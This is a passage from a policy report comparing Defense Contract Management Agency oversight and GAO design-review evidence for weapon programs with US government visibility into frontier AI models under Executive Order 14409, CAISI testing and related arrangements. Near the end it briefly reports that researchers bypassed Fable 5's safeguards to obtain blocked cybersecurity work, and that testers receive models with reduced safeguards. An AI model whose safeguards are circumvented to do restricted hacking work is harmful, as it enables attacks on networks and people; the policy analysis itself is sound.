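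Most software checks examine the contractor's process. For the missile's guidance software, a specialist might select 20 recent changes and confirm that another programmer reviewed each one, that the contractor ran the required tests, and that it recorded every defect. The specialist could also set a limit on open defects and check the contractor's figures against it each month. Because development moves quickly, DCMA suggests revisiting the schedule of checks regularly, perhaps once per development cycle.

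Before the contractor runs version 17 through the 10,000 simulated attacks, the specialist could check that the contractor had met the entry criteria and installed the right version in the approved test environment. Afterwards, the specialist could compare the report with the raw results. These checks would expose a contractor that tested an older version or left out failures, but it would still take someone who knows the waters where the Navy expects to use the missile to judge whether the simulated sea contained enough fishing boats of the right kinds.

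The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) requires software specialists to enroll in a professional development program before they monitor any work, and to complete its certification before they accept software for the government. Enrolling also gives a new specialist a mentor. The enrollment requirement seems a sensible minimum, because an inspector who cannot read a defect report has to rely on the contractor's explanation of it.

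### Corrective action requests

When specialists find that the contractor has broken a contractual requirement, they issue a corrective action request. They may not send an informal letter of concern instead. In *Addressing Contractor Noncompliances and Corrective Action Requests*, DCMA (2025) defines four levels:

| Level | When DCMA uses it | Who receives it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A minor fault that the contractor corrects promptly | The manager responsible for the fault | The contractor fixes it, with no written plan |
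| II | A fault that the contractor cannot correct promptly | The manager who can start corrective action | The contractor must submit a written plan |
| III | A serious fault, repeated findings or no response to an earlier request | The head of the company or business segment | A written plan, and possibly reduced payments or disallowed costs |
| IV | A serious fault, or a Level III request that has not worked | Segment or corporate management | A written plan, and a review of penalties that can include suspending payments or acceptance |

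Suppose the thermometer in the contractor's cold chamber reads five degrees too low, so the missile's motor casings have never been as cold as the records claim. A DCMA specialist issues a Level II request. The contractor's plan must identify the root cause, correct the fault, prevent it from recurring, and establish what else it affected, including products already delivered. The contractor may have to retest every casing that has been through the chamber.

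The specialist then checks that the contractor has made the promised changes and, later, that the changes worked. If the next thermometer also drifts, DCMA issues another request and considers raising the first to a higher level.

A contractor has up to 45 calendar days to submit its plan. If it does not reply, DCMA allows 10 more days and then escalates, so a contractor can delay escalation for 55 days by not replying. Submitting poor plans can delay it longer, because DCMA may reject up to three before it escalates and allows up to 10 business days for each revision. Three rejected plans could take about 73 days, plus DCMA's review time. After an escalation, the contractor has 10 calendar days to produce a plan. DCMA can escalate by more than one level at a time, but its local leaders can decide not to escalate if they are confident that the contractor will act.

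These deadlines suit a calibration fault better than a fast-moving software project. In 73 days, the missile's software team would deliver two more versions.

Contractors can often avoid a request by reporting their own mistakes. When DCMA staff observe a contractor's inspection, for example, they issue a request only if the contractor fails to identify and document a fault. This gives companies a good reason to disclose faults. It also means that a program manager needs to know whether a low number of requests reflects honest self-reporting, weak surveillance or good work.

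DCMA can monitor work at a subcontractor, but it normally cannot issue a request directly to one that has no contract of its own with the government. If the fault is at the company that makes the seeker, the DCMA specialist there drafts a request and passes it to a colleague who covers the main contractor. That colleague has five business days to acknowledge the draft and three more to issue the request. The main contractor then has to get its supplier to act.

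### What DCMA can stop

A corrective action request does not itself impose a penalty. The administrative contracting officer decides whether to impose a penalty, and can choose only from those the regulations and the contract allow. The officer might reduce payments, refuse to cover certain costs, disapprove one of the contractor's business systems, or end the government's agreement to bear the loss if a missile is damaged before delivery.

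DCMA needs a Level IV request to stop accepting finished products altogether, but specialists can hold back individual items more easily. For example, if they know or suspect that the first production missile does not conform to the contract, they cannot let the contractor ship it for first article testing unless the contracting officer tells them in writing to do so.

Stopping acceptance is a strong threat during production, when the contractor is paid for each missile it delivers. During development the contractor may deliver little except data and a few test missiles, so payments matter more. None of the remedies in DCMA's manual lets its staff cancel a design review, order engineers to stop work on a flawed design or refuse Milestone C. The staff can give their evidence to the program manager and the milestone decision authority, who can do those things.

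DCMA therefore provides a great deal of insight into the contractor's work, but it has limited power to enforce the contract and no power over faults that the contract does not cover.

### Can data replace visits?

DCMA plans on 1,476 hours of work a year from each full-time employee, or 1,290 overseas. An office in the United States that lost ten engineers would lose 14,760 hours a year, enough for 41 plans like the one for the missile. It would have to drop checks, get help from other offices or find ways to learn more from each hour.

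Data can help with the last of these. Specialists must already combine government, contractor and customer data when they review a plant each year. Suppose the contractor sends DCMA the share of guidance housings that pass inspection the first time. If that share falls from 97 to 78 percent, the likelihood rating would rise from 2 to 5 under DCMA's guidance for critical parts. The specialist would know to visit without watching any inspections.

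Specialists may also do some checks remotely, by examining records through the contractor's computer system or watching an inspection by video. After 12 months of documented surveillance, DCMA lets quality specialists use existing data for their yearly assessment of a contractor's inspection system instead of repeating the checklist. When data indicate that a process is under control, they can inspect smaller samples, except for critical safety items.

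But much of this data comes from the contractor. DCMA acknowledges that at a site it has never checked, the only data available may come from the contractor or the customer. A specialist who has visited the site can judge whether the pass rate is believable, perhaps because she knows that inspectors there used to rework housings before recording the first result. If DCMA replaces too many visits with data, it gradually loses its ability to check the data.

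Data tools are therefore most useful for deciding where to send people. They are a poor substitute for those people at new contractors, which have no history to analyze, and on new processes at established ones. A technology under development is also most likely to go wrong in these two situations.

### Knowing the plant too well

A specialist who has spent years at one plant knows things that a visiting team would miss. She may notice that an experienced test manager has left, that the night shift has stopped filling in its logs, or that engineers have started avoiding a particular question. Several of the signs DCMA uses to identify a likely failure, such as new managers and untrained staff, are easiest to see from inside the plant. Contractors' employees may also be more willing to mention a problem to someone they know.

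The same familiarity can weaken her independence. Regulators and inspectors sometimes come to share the outlook of the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. This can happen without bribery or bad intentions. She has seen the contractor solve 50 problems and expects it to solve the next one. She also needs its cooperation for access and convenient appointments, and it is harder to anger a plant manager she sees regularly than a distant program office.

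The risk ratings can make this worse. A contractor with a good record gets a lower likelihood rating, and therefore fewer checks. This is usually efficient, but if the specialist has been too generous, she will visit less often and find less evidence that she was wrong.

DCMA has some protection against this. Specialists must justify each rating in writing with evidence specific to the process, and supervisors review the plans at least once a year. Customer complaints and outside audits also affect the ratings. However, supervisors mainly review the plan and the records, so they can spot a rating that does not match its explanation but not something the specialist failed to write down. The general manual sets no limit on how long a specialist may cover the same plant.

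DCMA's separation from the program office protects its staff from a different pressure, the need to defend the missile's schedule. They can therefore report that the contractor is not ready for its critical design review even when the program manager would prefer to go ahead. But this independence is also incomplete, because the Navy can withhold functions from DCMA.

Rotating every specialist regularly would reduce capture but lose knowledge that took years to build. It would be better to keep the resident specialist and have someone from another office repeat a few of the high-risk checks each year without seeing the first results. DCMA already lets offices ask one another for help when they are short of hours. Using some of that help for second opinions would leave less time for inspections elsewhere, but it would test the resident specialist's judgment as well as the contractor's work.

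## How well the reviews have worked

A design review protects a program only if the reviewers find the problem, the person who decides learns of it, and that person acts on it. In the case of the overweight Navy missile, the reviewers might accept the contractor's calculated weights and miss the problem. They might find it, but the program manager might leave it out of the briefing for the Navy's acquisition chief. Or the chief might be fully informed and approve production anyway, because Congress expects missiles by a certain year. The missile falls short of its range in all three cases, but better engineers would help only in the first.

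Most of the evidence comes from GAO, which spent about two decades comparing weapon programs with a short list of practices it had seen in successful companies. Its figures cover cost and schedule but not how often a review caught a dangerous fault, which would matter most to a government applying the method to AI.

### Drawings and cost growth

GAO's model has three "knowledge points", each a set of things managers should know about a program before they commit more money. Before development starts, the technology should be mature and the requirements should fit the available time and funds. By the critical design review (CDR), the design should be stable. The usual sign of this is that engineers have released at least 90 percent of the drawings for manufacturing. By the start of production, the critical manufacturing processes should be under statistical control, which means they consistently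 turn out parts within tolerance.

GAO's *Best Practices* (2002) compares five programs on this basis. Cost growth and delay run from about the time of the CDR:

| Program | Drawings complete at CDR | Critical processes in control at production | Unit cost growth | Production delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-9X air-to-air missile | 95% | Unknown | 4% | 1 month |
| F/A-18E/F fighter | 56% | 78% | None | 3 months |
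| F-22 fighter | 26% | 44% | 23% | 18 months |
| PAC-3 Patriot missile | 21% | 35% | 159% | 39 months |
| ATIRCM/CMWS, which protects aircraft from missiles | 21% | 0% | 182% | 34 months |

The AIM-9X team built and tested engineering prototypes before its critical design review in 1999. The estimated cost of development and production then rose only from $2.82 billion to $2.96 billion by the end of 2001.

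The F-22 program held its critical design review (CDR) in 1995 with about a quarter of the drawings finished, declared the design stable and started building. It did not finish 90 percent of the drawings until 1998. In the meantime, large sections of the first aircraft arrived incomplete at final assembly, and workers had to put them together out of sequence. An independent team found in 1997 that the first three aircraft were taking far more labor than planned. The estimated development cost rose from $19.5 billion at the CDR to $26.1 billion in December 2001, a 34 percent increase.

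An ordinary design review was enough to discover that three-quarters of the F-22's drawings were missing. At the 1997 design review for ATIRCM/CMWS, the program's managers knew that a critical component needed a major redesign, but they judged the risk acceptable. Two years later, the development cost had risen by 160 percent.

Starting to build too early also leads to rework. PAC-3 had few of its manufacturing processes in control, and workers built, tested and reworked each seeker four times on average before it was acceptable.

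The F/A-18E/F fits the pattern less well. It had finished barely half its drawings, yet its unit cost didn't grow. GAO points out that the program had finished most of the higher-level drawings, which show how the parts fit together, and that the aircraft was a variant of one already in service. The AIM-9X also built on a long line of earlier missiles. Both of the successful programs therefore started with an easier job, which makes it hard to tell how much the finished drawings helped.

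### The statistical studies

Five programs are too few for statistics, and GAO later tried a larger group. In 2018 GAO ran what it called an exploratory analysis of 15 programs in production, checking eight practices against growth in cost and schedule. Programs had significantly lower growth if they had followed one or more of these three:

- They demonstrated, before development, that all critical technologies were very close to their final form and worked in a relevant environment.
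- They completed a preliminary design review (PDR) before development.
- They released at least 90 percent of design drawings by the CDR.

GAO expanded the analysis to 17 programs in 2019 and found the same three. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020), which expanded the sample to 21, reports that unit costs fell by 13.1 percent among programs that completed a PDR before development and rose by 33.6 percent among the others. GAO describes the gap as "46.7% less unit cost growth", but it is a difference of 46.7 percentage points. The figures for later years also appear to be percentage-point differences.

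| Practice | Outcome | 2020 (21 programs) | 2021 (24 programs) | 2022 (27 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDR before development | Unit cost growth | 46.7 lower | 43.3 lower | 36.4 lower |
| | Schedule growth | 34.7 lower | 34.1 lower | 31.7 lower |
| 90 percent of drawings by CDR | Unit cost growth | 50.6 lower | 53.3 lower | 49.0 lower |
| | Schedule growth | 40.0 lower | 50.3 lower | 46.1 lower |
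| Test of an integrated prototype | Unit cost growth | No significant result | 29.1 lower | 26.4 lower |
| | Schedule growth | 29.9 lower | 30.2 lower | 31.4 lower |

In 2020, testing a prototype of the whole system replaced near-final technology among the practices with significant results. In 2022, GAO also found that programs that had demonstrated their critical processes on a pilot production line, as it recommends, had more schedule growth than programs that had not. GAO had no explanation for this.

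### What 27 programs can show

Programs with an early PDR had less cost growth, but there are several reasons to doubt that the PDR accounts for all of the difference. Press accounts have nonetheless tended to treat such gaps as savings. Defense One (2022), for example, reported that practices such as an early PDR "can save 36 percent on growth in cost".

In a small group, one program with extreme cost growth can dominate the average. Suppose ten programs skip a practice. Nine have cost growth of 20 percent and the tenth has 180 percent, so the average is 36 percent. If the programs that followed the practice average 10 percent, the gap is 26 points, but it would be 10 points without the tenth program.

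Some of the groups compared in GAO's statistical analysis were probably very small. Among 42 programs that GAO surveyed in 2021, three had tested an integrated prototype in time and 23 had not. Nine had followed the practice for drawings and 19 had not, while 14 had held an early preliminary design review and 20 had not. The survey and the statistical analysis used different sets of programs, but if the sets were similar, the result for prototypes depends on about three programs. GAO could not test several other practices because too few programs had followed them.

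Testing many practices also makes chance findings more likely. If none of the eight practices made any difference, and GAO tested each one against both cost and schedule at the usual 5 percent level, it would still have a 56 percent chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁶, treating the tests as independent). Repeating the analysis each year is weaker confirmation than it seems, because each sample is mostly the previous one with a few programs added.

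A larger sample would not solve the problem that easier programs are more likely to finish their drawings on time. Suppose ten upgrades of existing weapons always have 5 percent cost growth, and ten entirely new weapons always have 50 percent. An upgrade has fewer new parts to draw, so eight of the upgrades finish their drawings by the critical design review (CDR) and only two of the new weapons do. The programs that finished would average 14 percent cost growth and the rest 41 percent, even though finishing the drawings made no difference to either kind.

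- Programs that finished their drawings average (8 × 5 + 2 × 50) ÷ 10 = 14 percent growth.
- Programs that did not finish average (2 × 5 + 8 × 50) ÷ 10 = 41 percent growth.

The drawings may have caused none of the 27-point gap. To rule this out, GAO would have to compare upgrades with upgrades and new weapons with new weapons, but 27 programs are too few to split into many such groups.

Cost growth is an imperfect measure of how well the PDR works, because it depends on the estimate as well as the final cost. Suppose each Navy missile ends up costing $1.3 million. If the program estimates $1 million before the PDR, growth is 30 percent. If it waits for the PDR and estimates $1.2 million, growth is about 8 percent, although the missile costs the same. Congress has not saved any money, but it can decide whether to buy the missile based on a more accurate price.

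The practices probably help, because the case histories show a plausible mechanism and the results for early PDRs and finished drawings were in the same direction every year. The size of the benefit is less certain. A program that forced a novel design through an early PDR should expect much less than 36 points of benefit.

### The A-12

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were developing the A-12 attack aircraft for the Navy under a fixed-price contract. In December 1989 the Navy accepted the second phase of the aircraft's critical design review although the contractors had not finished the work, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992). The program office therefore knew, or should have known, that the design was behind schedule.

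That same month, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. On April 26, 1990, he testified that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that development would stay under the contract's price ceiling. On June 1, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would slip significantly, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would miss some of its performance specifications. These dates come from GAO's account of the program.

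In July the Secretary of the Navy ordered an inquiry by Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer. He found that the two companies had discovered "increasing cost and schedule variances" and had not alerted the Navy in good time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*. Earned value reports are supposed to expose such variances. The Navy's program manager kept describing the A-12 as on track until after Cheney's review, even though a Pentagon analyst had already detected a possible overrun. At one point somebody filed away a report on the aircraft's problems and forgot it.

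Secrecy made all this easier. Program offices normally sent Navy headquarters a regular performance report, but the A-12 office did not. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the software that prepared it ran on a mainframe in a private facility that lacked clearance for such a highly classified aircraft.

One warning did reach John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, when a Pentagon official named Christle reported his concern about the cost. Betti telephoned the two contractors and then sent Cheney a memo with their view. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded that Betti had "erred in accepting those general assurances", because he had not made the Navy or the companies show what was wrong with Christle's figures (Los Angeles Times (1990)).

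The warning failed to get through at more than one point. The contractors kept what they knew from the Navy, the program manager gave his superiors a reassuring account, and classification removed a report that might have contradicted him. Betti did have the analysis, but he made a different mistake by asking the people with the most to lose whether it was right.

The Navy required the vice admiral in charge of its aircraft command to retire, and it censured the program manager and his immediate superior. Cheney accepted Betti's resignation two days after the inspector general testified to Congress, according to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* by Abba (2026), who was DoD's senior analyst for contract performance at the time.

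DoD terminated the aircraft contract in 1991, after spending about $3 billion. The Navy and the contractors still disagreed about the total cost of development, which the Navy expected to be $7.5 billion and the contractors $5.4 billion. GAO found that the first flight had slipped from June 1990 to September 1992.

The Navy had plenty of paperwork. It had paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews and had received data under more than 2,700 requirements, according to *Naval Aviation*, another GAO report on the program. A contract that pays for completed reviews gives the company a strong reason to get each one accepted. A seventh review would probably have changed nothing, but it might have helped if someone outside the Navy had been able to take the contractors' data straight to Cheney.

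### The Constellation frigate

Thirty years later, the Navy planned to buy 20 Constellation-class frigates, which are small surface warships, and ordered six before it had finished designing them. In this case, the gaps in the design were not secret.

The first ship of a class is also its test article, so the practice of testing an integrated prototype does not apply. GAO instead uses a single measure of design knowledge for ships. It says the Navy should complete the basic and functional design, including 100 percent of the three-dimensional model, before construction. This design sets the ship's structure and the routes of its main pipes and cables, and the shipyard then turns it into detailed instructions for its workers.

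GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) recounts that the Navy exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for the six frigates before it had met that standard. At the start of 2022, the Navy could still have delayed construction. That year GAO listed the frigate among three programs that had not yet reached their design review and could still gain the knowledge they needed. But the shipyard began building the lead ship before the design was finished, and by May 2024 GAO reported that the unstable design had stalled construction. It recommended that the Navy assess whether the functional and detailed designs were complete before starting the second ship.

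A measure of completeness works only if finished parts of a design stay finished. If engineers move a bulkhead after modeling the compartments on both sides, the percentage complete should fall, and the yard may have to cut out steel it has already welded.

By 2023 the program had delayed its first operational capability by a year. In November 2025 the Secretary of the Navy reduced the class from 20 ships to two and ended work on the other four under contract. GAO reports that in March 2026 senior officials said the Navy had told the shipbuilder, Fincantieri Marinette Marine, to pause orders of material for the remaining two while it evaluated whether it needed the ships. In June the Navy was still assessing what capability, if any, they would provide. It plans to spend $2 billion on other work for the shipbuilder and on training and keeping its workforce. The Navy now wants a new frigate,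 the FF(X), which will be its third attempt at a workable small warship.

Officials had reasons to go ahead. A shipyard without work lays off welders who may not return, and a program that doesn't commit its money can lose it to a rival. GAO blames the budget process for rewarding programs that award large contracts early. Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapon programs, told Federal News Network that once DoD has approved a program and started awarding contracts, "it's really difficult to stop that inertia".

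GAO had found a related incentive in 2002. Program managers depend on annual funding, which bad news can threaten, so they and their contractors tend to put off work that would reveal problems. This is a serious difficulty for any system of reviews, since a program may reach its critical design review (CDR) with few drawings partly because its managers and contractors were reluctant to uncover problems.

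### Late programs in 2026

GAO's July 2026 assessment suggests that DoD has not solved these problems. The average of over 12 years to deliver a first capability is a forecast for programs still under way, and it is getting worse. The 43 major programs that have already delivered took 132 months on average, while the 17 scheduled to deliver later are forecast to take 149. The forecast excludes six programs that have no new date yet, mostly because of long delays.

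Some of the published dates are also hard to believe. Only two programs officially delayed their first capability by more than a year, compared with six in the previous assessment. But another eight delayed earlier steps, such as operational testing or the decision on full production, without moving the capability date. The Navy's Columbia-class submarine program reports a six-month delay to its first capability, although it estimates that the lead submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. An official who sees only the capability date may think a program has recovered when it has only used up the slack in its schedule.

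The middle tier was supposed to be faster, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies, some only at readiness level 3 or 4, which means laboratory work. Eight of those 18 programs remain on the pathway, and seven of the eight still have immature technology. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, which entered the rapid fielding path with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

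The contrast supports GAO's recommendation that programs start with mature technology, but it has the same weakness as the 2002 comparison. The F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that the United States was already selling abroad. Near-final technology is also the practice that dropped out of GAO's significant results in 2020, which fits poorly with the recommendation.

### From knowledge points to iterative development

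GAO has changed its mind about part of the remedy. In its knowledge points, it assumed that a program would settle its requirements, then its design, then its manufacturing. In July 2023 GAO reported that leading companies deliver complex products quickly through repeated cycles of design, development and production. It now criticizes DoD for being too "linear", a criticism that applies fairly well to the milestone system.

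| | Linear development | Iterative development |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Fixed in full at the start | Take shape as the team shows what works |
| Focus | Complying with the original requirements | Users and the effect on the mission |
| Measure of progress | A cost, schedule and performance baseline set early | Repeated judgments about whether the results justify more investment |

An iterative version of the Navy missile might begin with a new motor and the seeker from an existing missile, which would already give the fleet more range. GAO calls this a minimum viable product, meaning one with just enough capability for users to find it worth having. The new seeker would arrive in a later version once it worked, and if it never did, the Navy would still have a useful missile.

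The companies GAO studied review the case for each product at least every six months, looking at users' needs, the design, its value and the schedule. At any of these reviews, they can drop an immature technology or stop the whole effort. They hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for the minimum viable product, then stop changing the hardware and prepare to build it.

That approach keeps much of the old model. The team still has to prove its technology and stabilize its design before the company spends heavily. The reviews are more frequent and each covers a smaller step, so refusing approval sets the program back less. It mainly drops the assumption that officials can specify in the first year everything the weapon should do in the twelfth.

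The evidence for the change is weaker than GAO's confidence suggests. GAO picked the 14 companies in its 2023 study partly because they were financially successful and known for innovation. Companies that worked iteratively and failed would not have been included, so the study cannot show how often the method works. Hardware also limits iteration. A company can add features to a phone through software, but the Navy cannot send an unfinished submarine to sea to get feedback from its crew.

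Most weapon programs have not tried iterative development. GAO says that DoD has implemented almost none of GAO's recommendations on the approach, and that DoD's policies still treat it as mainly for software.

### Do the reviews cause the delay?

Supporters of the 2025 reforms blame the reviews for slow delivery, and GAO's complaint about "20th-century oversight frameworks" now gives that view some support.

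Two middle-tier programs seem to show that work can move quickly without milestone reviews. GAO found in 2023 that the F-15EX and an Army vehicle called Mobile Protected Firepower had each completed the pathway's objectives in less than four years. Both relied mostly on mature technology. However, the Army vehicle later became the M-10 Booker, which the Army canceled in 2025 as part of an effort to cut obsolete and redundant systems. A program can keep to its schedule, use proven parts and still produce something its users no longer want, which is a reason to revisit requirements and a weak argument for speed.

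The opposing view is that programs run late because officials let them proceed without the knowledge that the reviews were meant to provide. For example, the Navy did not require the contractor for the Orca, a large unmanned submarine, to demonstrate that it was ready to build the prototypes. Skipping that check may have saved a few months at the beginning, but it was part of the reason that the effort was more than three years late and at least $242 million over cost by 2023.

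The Air Force had a similar experience with the Air-launched Rapid Response Weapon, a hypersonic missile in the middle tier. It planned three booster tests for fiscal 2021. Two attempts at the first test failed, and the program stopped to find out why. Another booster test failed soon afterwards, and an 11-month delay then used up all the spare time in the five-year schedule. No milestone review caused these problems. Six of the 16 rapid prototyping efforts that GAO followed from 2022 to 2023 had delayed their operational demonstrations by at least a year since they began.

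GAO's main measure of delay cannot settle the dispute. It runs from the start of a program to its first capability, so it combines months spent waiting for approval with months spent fixing a booster. A fair test would need to separate the two and account for officials choosing which programs go into the middle tier.

Even so, the second explanation fits the known cases better. The F-22, the frigate and the Orca ran late after going ahead with too little knowledge of their designs or their readiness to build, not because a reviewer held them up. Experience with the middle tier also shows that removing milestones does not make immature technology mature. Critics of reviews are right, though, that a program gets almost no protection for the time and money it spends on a CDR if it fails to meet the criteria and proceeds anyway.

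The companies that GAO visited in 2002 had a simple way to avoid this. If a team did not meet the criteria at a decision point, executives could cancel the product, delay the decision until the team was ready, or go ahead with a detailed plan for meeting each missing criterion by a fixed date. On that date, they would consider canceling or delaying again. One company added that if a major milestone slipped, the end date should move too. Under those rules, the F-22's managers could still have started building in 1995 with a quarter of their drawings, but they would have had to set a date for the rest, and someone would have been responsible for stopping them if they missed it.

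## What the government can see of frontier AI models before release

The F-22's managers knew how many drawings were missing when they started building the aircraft, but US officials have no comparable measure of a frontier AI model in training. As of December 2026, no federal rule requires a company to report that it has begun a training run. Officials mostly see what companies agree to show them, usually once the model is close to release.

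### Executive Order 14409

The main federal arrangement for seeing frontier AI models before release is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The Center for American Progress traces the order to that announcement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

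The order concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability reaches a certain threshold. Agencies measure that ability with a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), DoD's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models are covered (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. If it had 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, a model that completed only 20 would not qualify, even if it could guide someone through growing a dangerous virus.

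The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure
- help the government choose those partners

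A developer can therefore ask for a ruling while it is still training a model. The government cannot require it to ask, and the order does not specify when in development to make the request or set a deadline for the answer. The order also has no rule for a model that changes after the ruling. If a model completes 40 of the 100 tasks after pretraining and 65 after post-training, a ruling after pretraining that it does not qualify would be out of date by release. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer that disagrees with a ruling has little ability to challenge it because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard.

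An invented schedule shows how late the 30 days come:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 5 | Pretraining starts |
| April 5 | Pretraining ends, and the company's staff begin using the model |
| July 31 | Post-training ends |
| August 2 | Earliest government access under a 30-day window |
| September 1 | Release to trusted partners |
| September 15 | Public release |

The government first sees the model after nearly seven months of training and four months of use inside the company. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On this schedule, a 90-day window would have given officials access from June 3, early enough to test the model during the last two months of post-training.

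### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House chose to share the details only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and it had still not published them when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October (2026).

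People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies must store a model under review in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. They also said that officials had encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, instead of early versions. The order allows rulings on models under development, but officials seem to prefer finished ones.

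There are good reasons to prefer testing a nearly finished model. The results apply to the product people will use, while an early version may be worse at hacking only because the company has not yet taught it to use software tools. Each extra transfer of an unreleased model also gives thieves another chance to steal it. But if the tests find a serious problem in August, the company has already paid for the training and announced a release date, and it will want to add a filter instead of redoing the work done since April.

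According to Axios, the framework also covers only closed models, whose parameters the company does not publish. This is a large gap. Review before release is more valuable for open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the government sees even of the closed models. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also says participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and model design. The answers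 could teach officials something about training, but the order does not oblige companies to give them.

Much of the secrecy is unnecessary. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that it is reasonable to review these models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. But she notes that export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while agencies kept their assessment methods secret. She argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. Companies could use a published threshold to prepare evidence during training, much as a weapon contractor prepares for a review whose criteria it has known for years.

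### Stopping a release without a licensing law

Section 3 of the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or "preclearance" for new models. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president could not have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But within a month the government had taken one model off the market and delayed another.

On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, a publicly sold model, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

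Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that Anthropic had tried to block. A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same work, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported it in an open letter. Fable 5 returned on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

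On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The company objected to making such a process "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy RANE. The administration approved a broad release about two weeks later.

The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, since Anthropic's models had already been off the market for two weeks when OpenAI limited its release, but it overstates the legal position. A licensing system has an application, a standard and a decision that a company can appeal, and none of these existed for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have refused and gone to court if the government acted against it, although few companies would want to try.

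The Defense Contract Management Agency's staff see much of what happens in weapons acquisition but have little power to stop it. In June the government had roughly the opposite problem with AI. It could stop a model from reaching customers, but it intervened in Fable 5 only after release, based on evidence from another company's researchers.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing unreleased models for the government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most people still use the older name.

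CAISI tests models under agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

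Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a public model may refuse to write an attack program that it could write. Testers who see only refusals learn how well the safeguard works but very little about the danger if someone gets around it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The agreements also allow classified testing, so specialists from other agencies can design tests using secret knowledge of weapons or networks.

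NIST describes access to models before and after release, but does not mention access to training logs, training data or a series of saved checkpoints. CAISI can therefore measure what a model does when the company hands it over, but it cannot tell from those measurements when an ability appeared or what the company did to produce it.

CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, as the Atlantic Council notes. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could now alter the center's results, while others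 hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord may produce new evidence about training, but by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

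### The 2023 duty to report training runs

The federal government once required companies to report on training while it was going on. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training very large models or planned to. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

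The duty applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A model with 200 billion parameters would have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold after training on about 83 trillion tokens.

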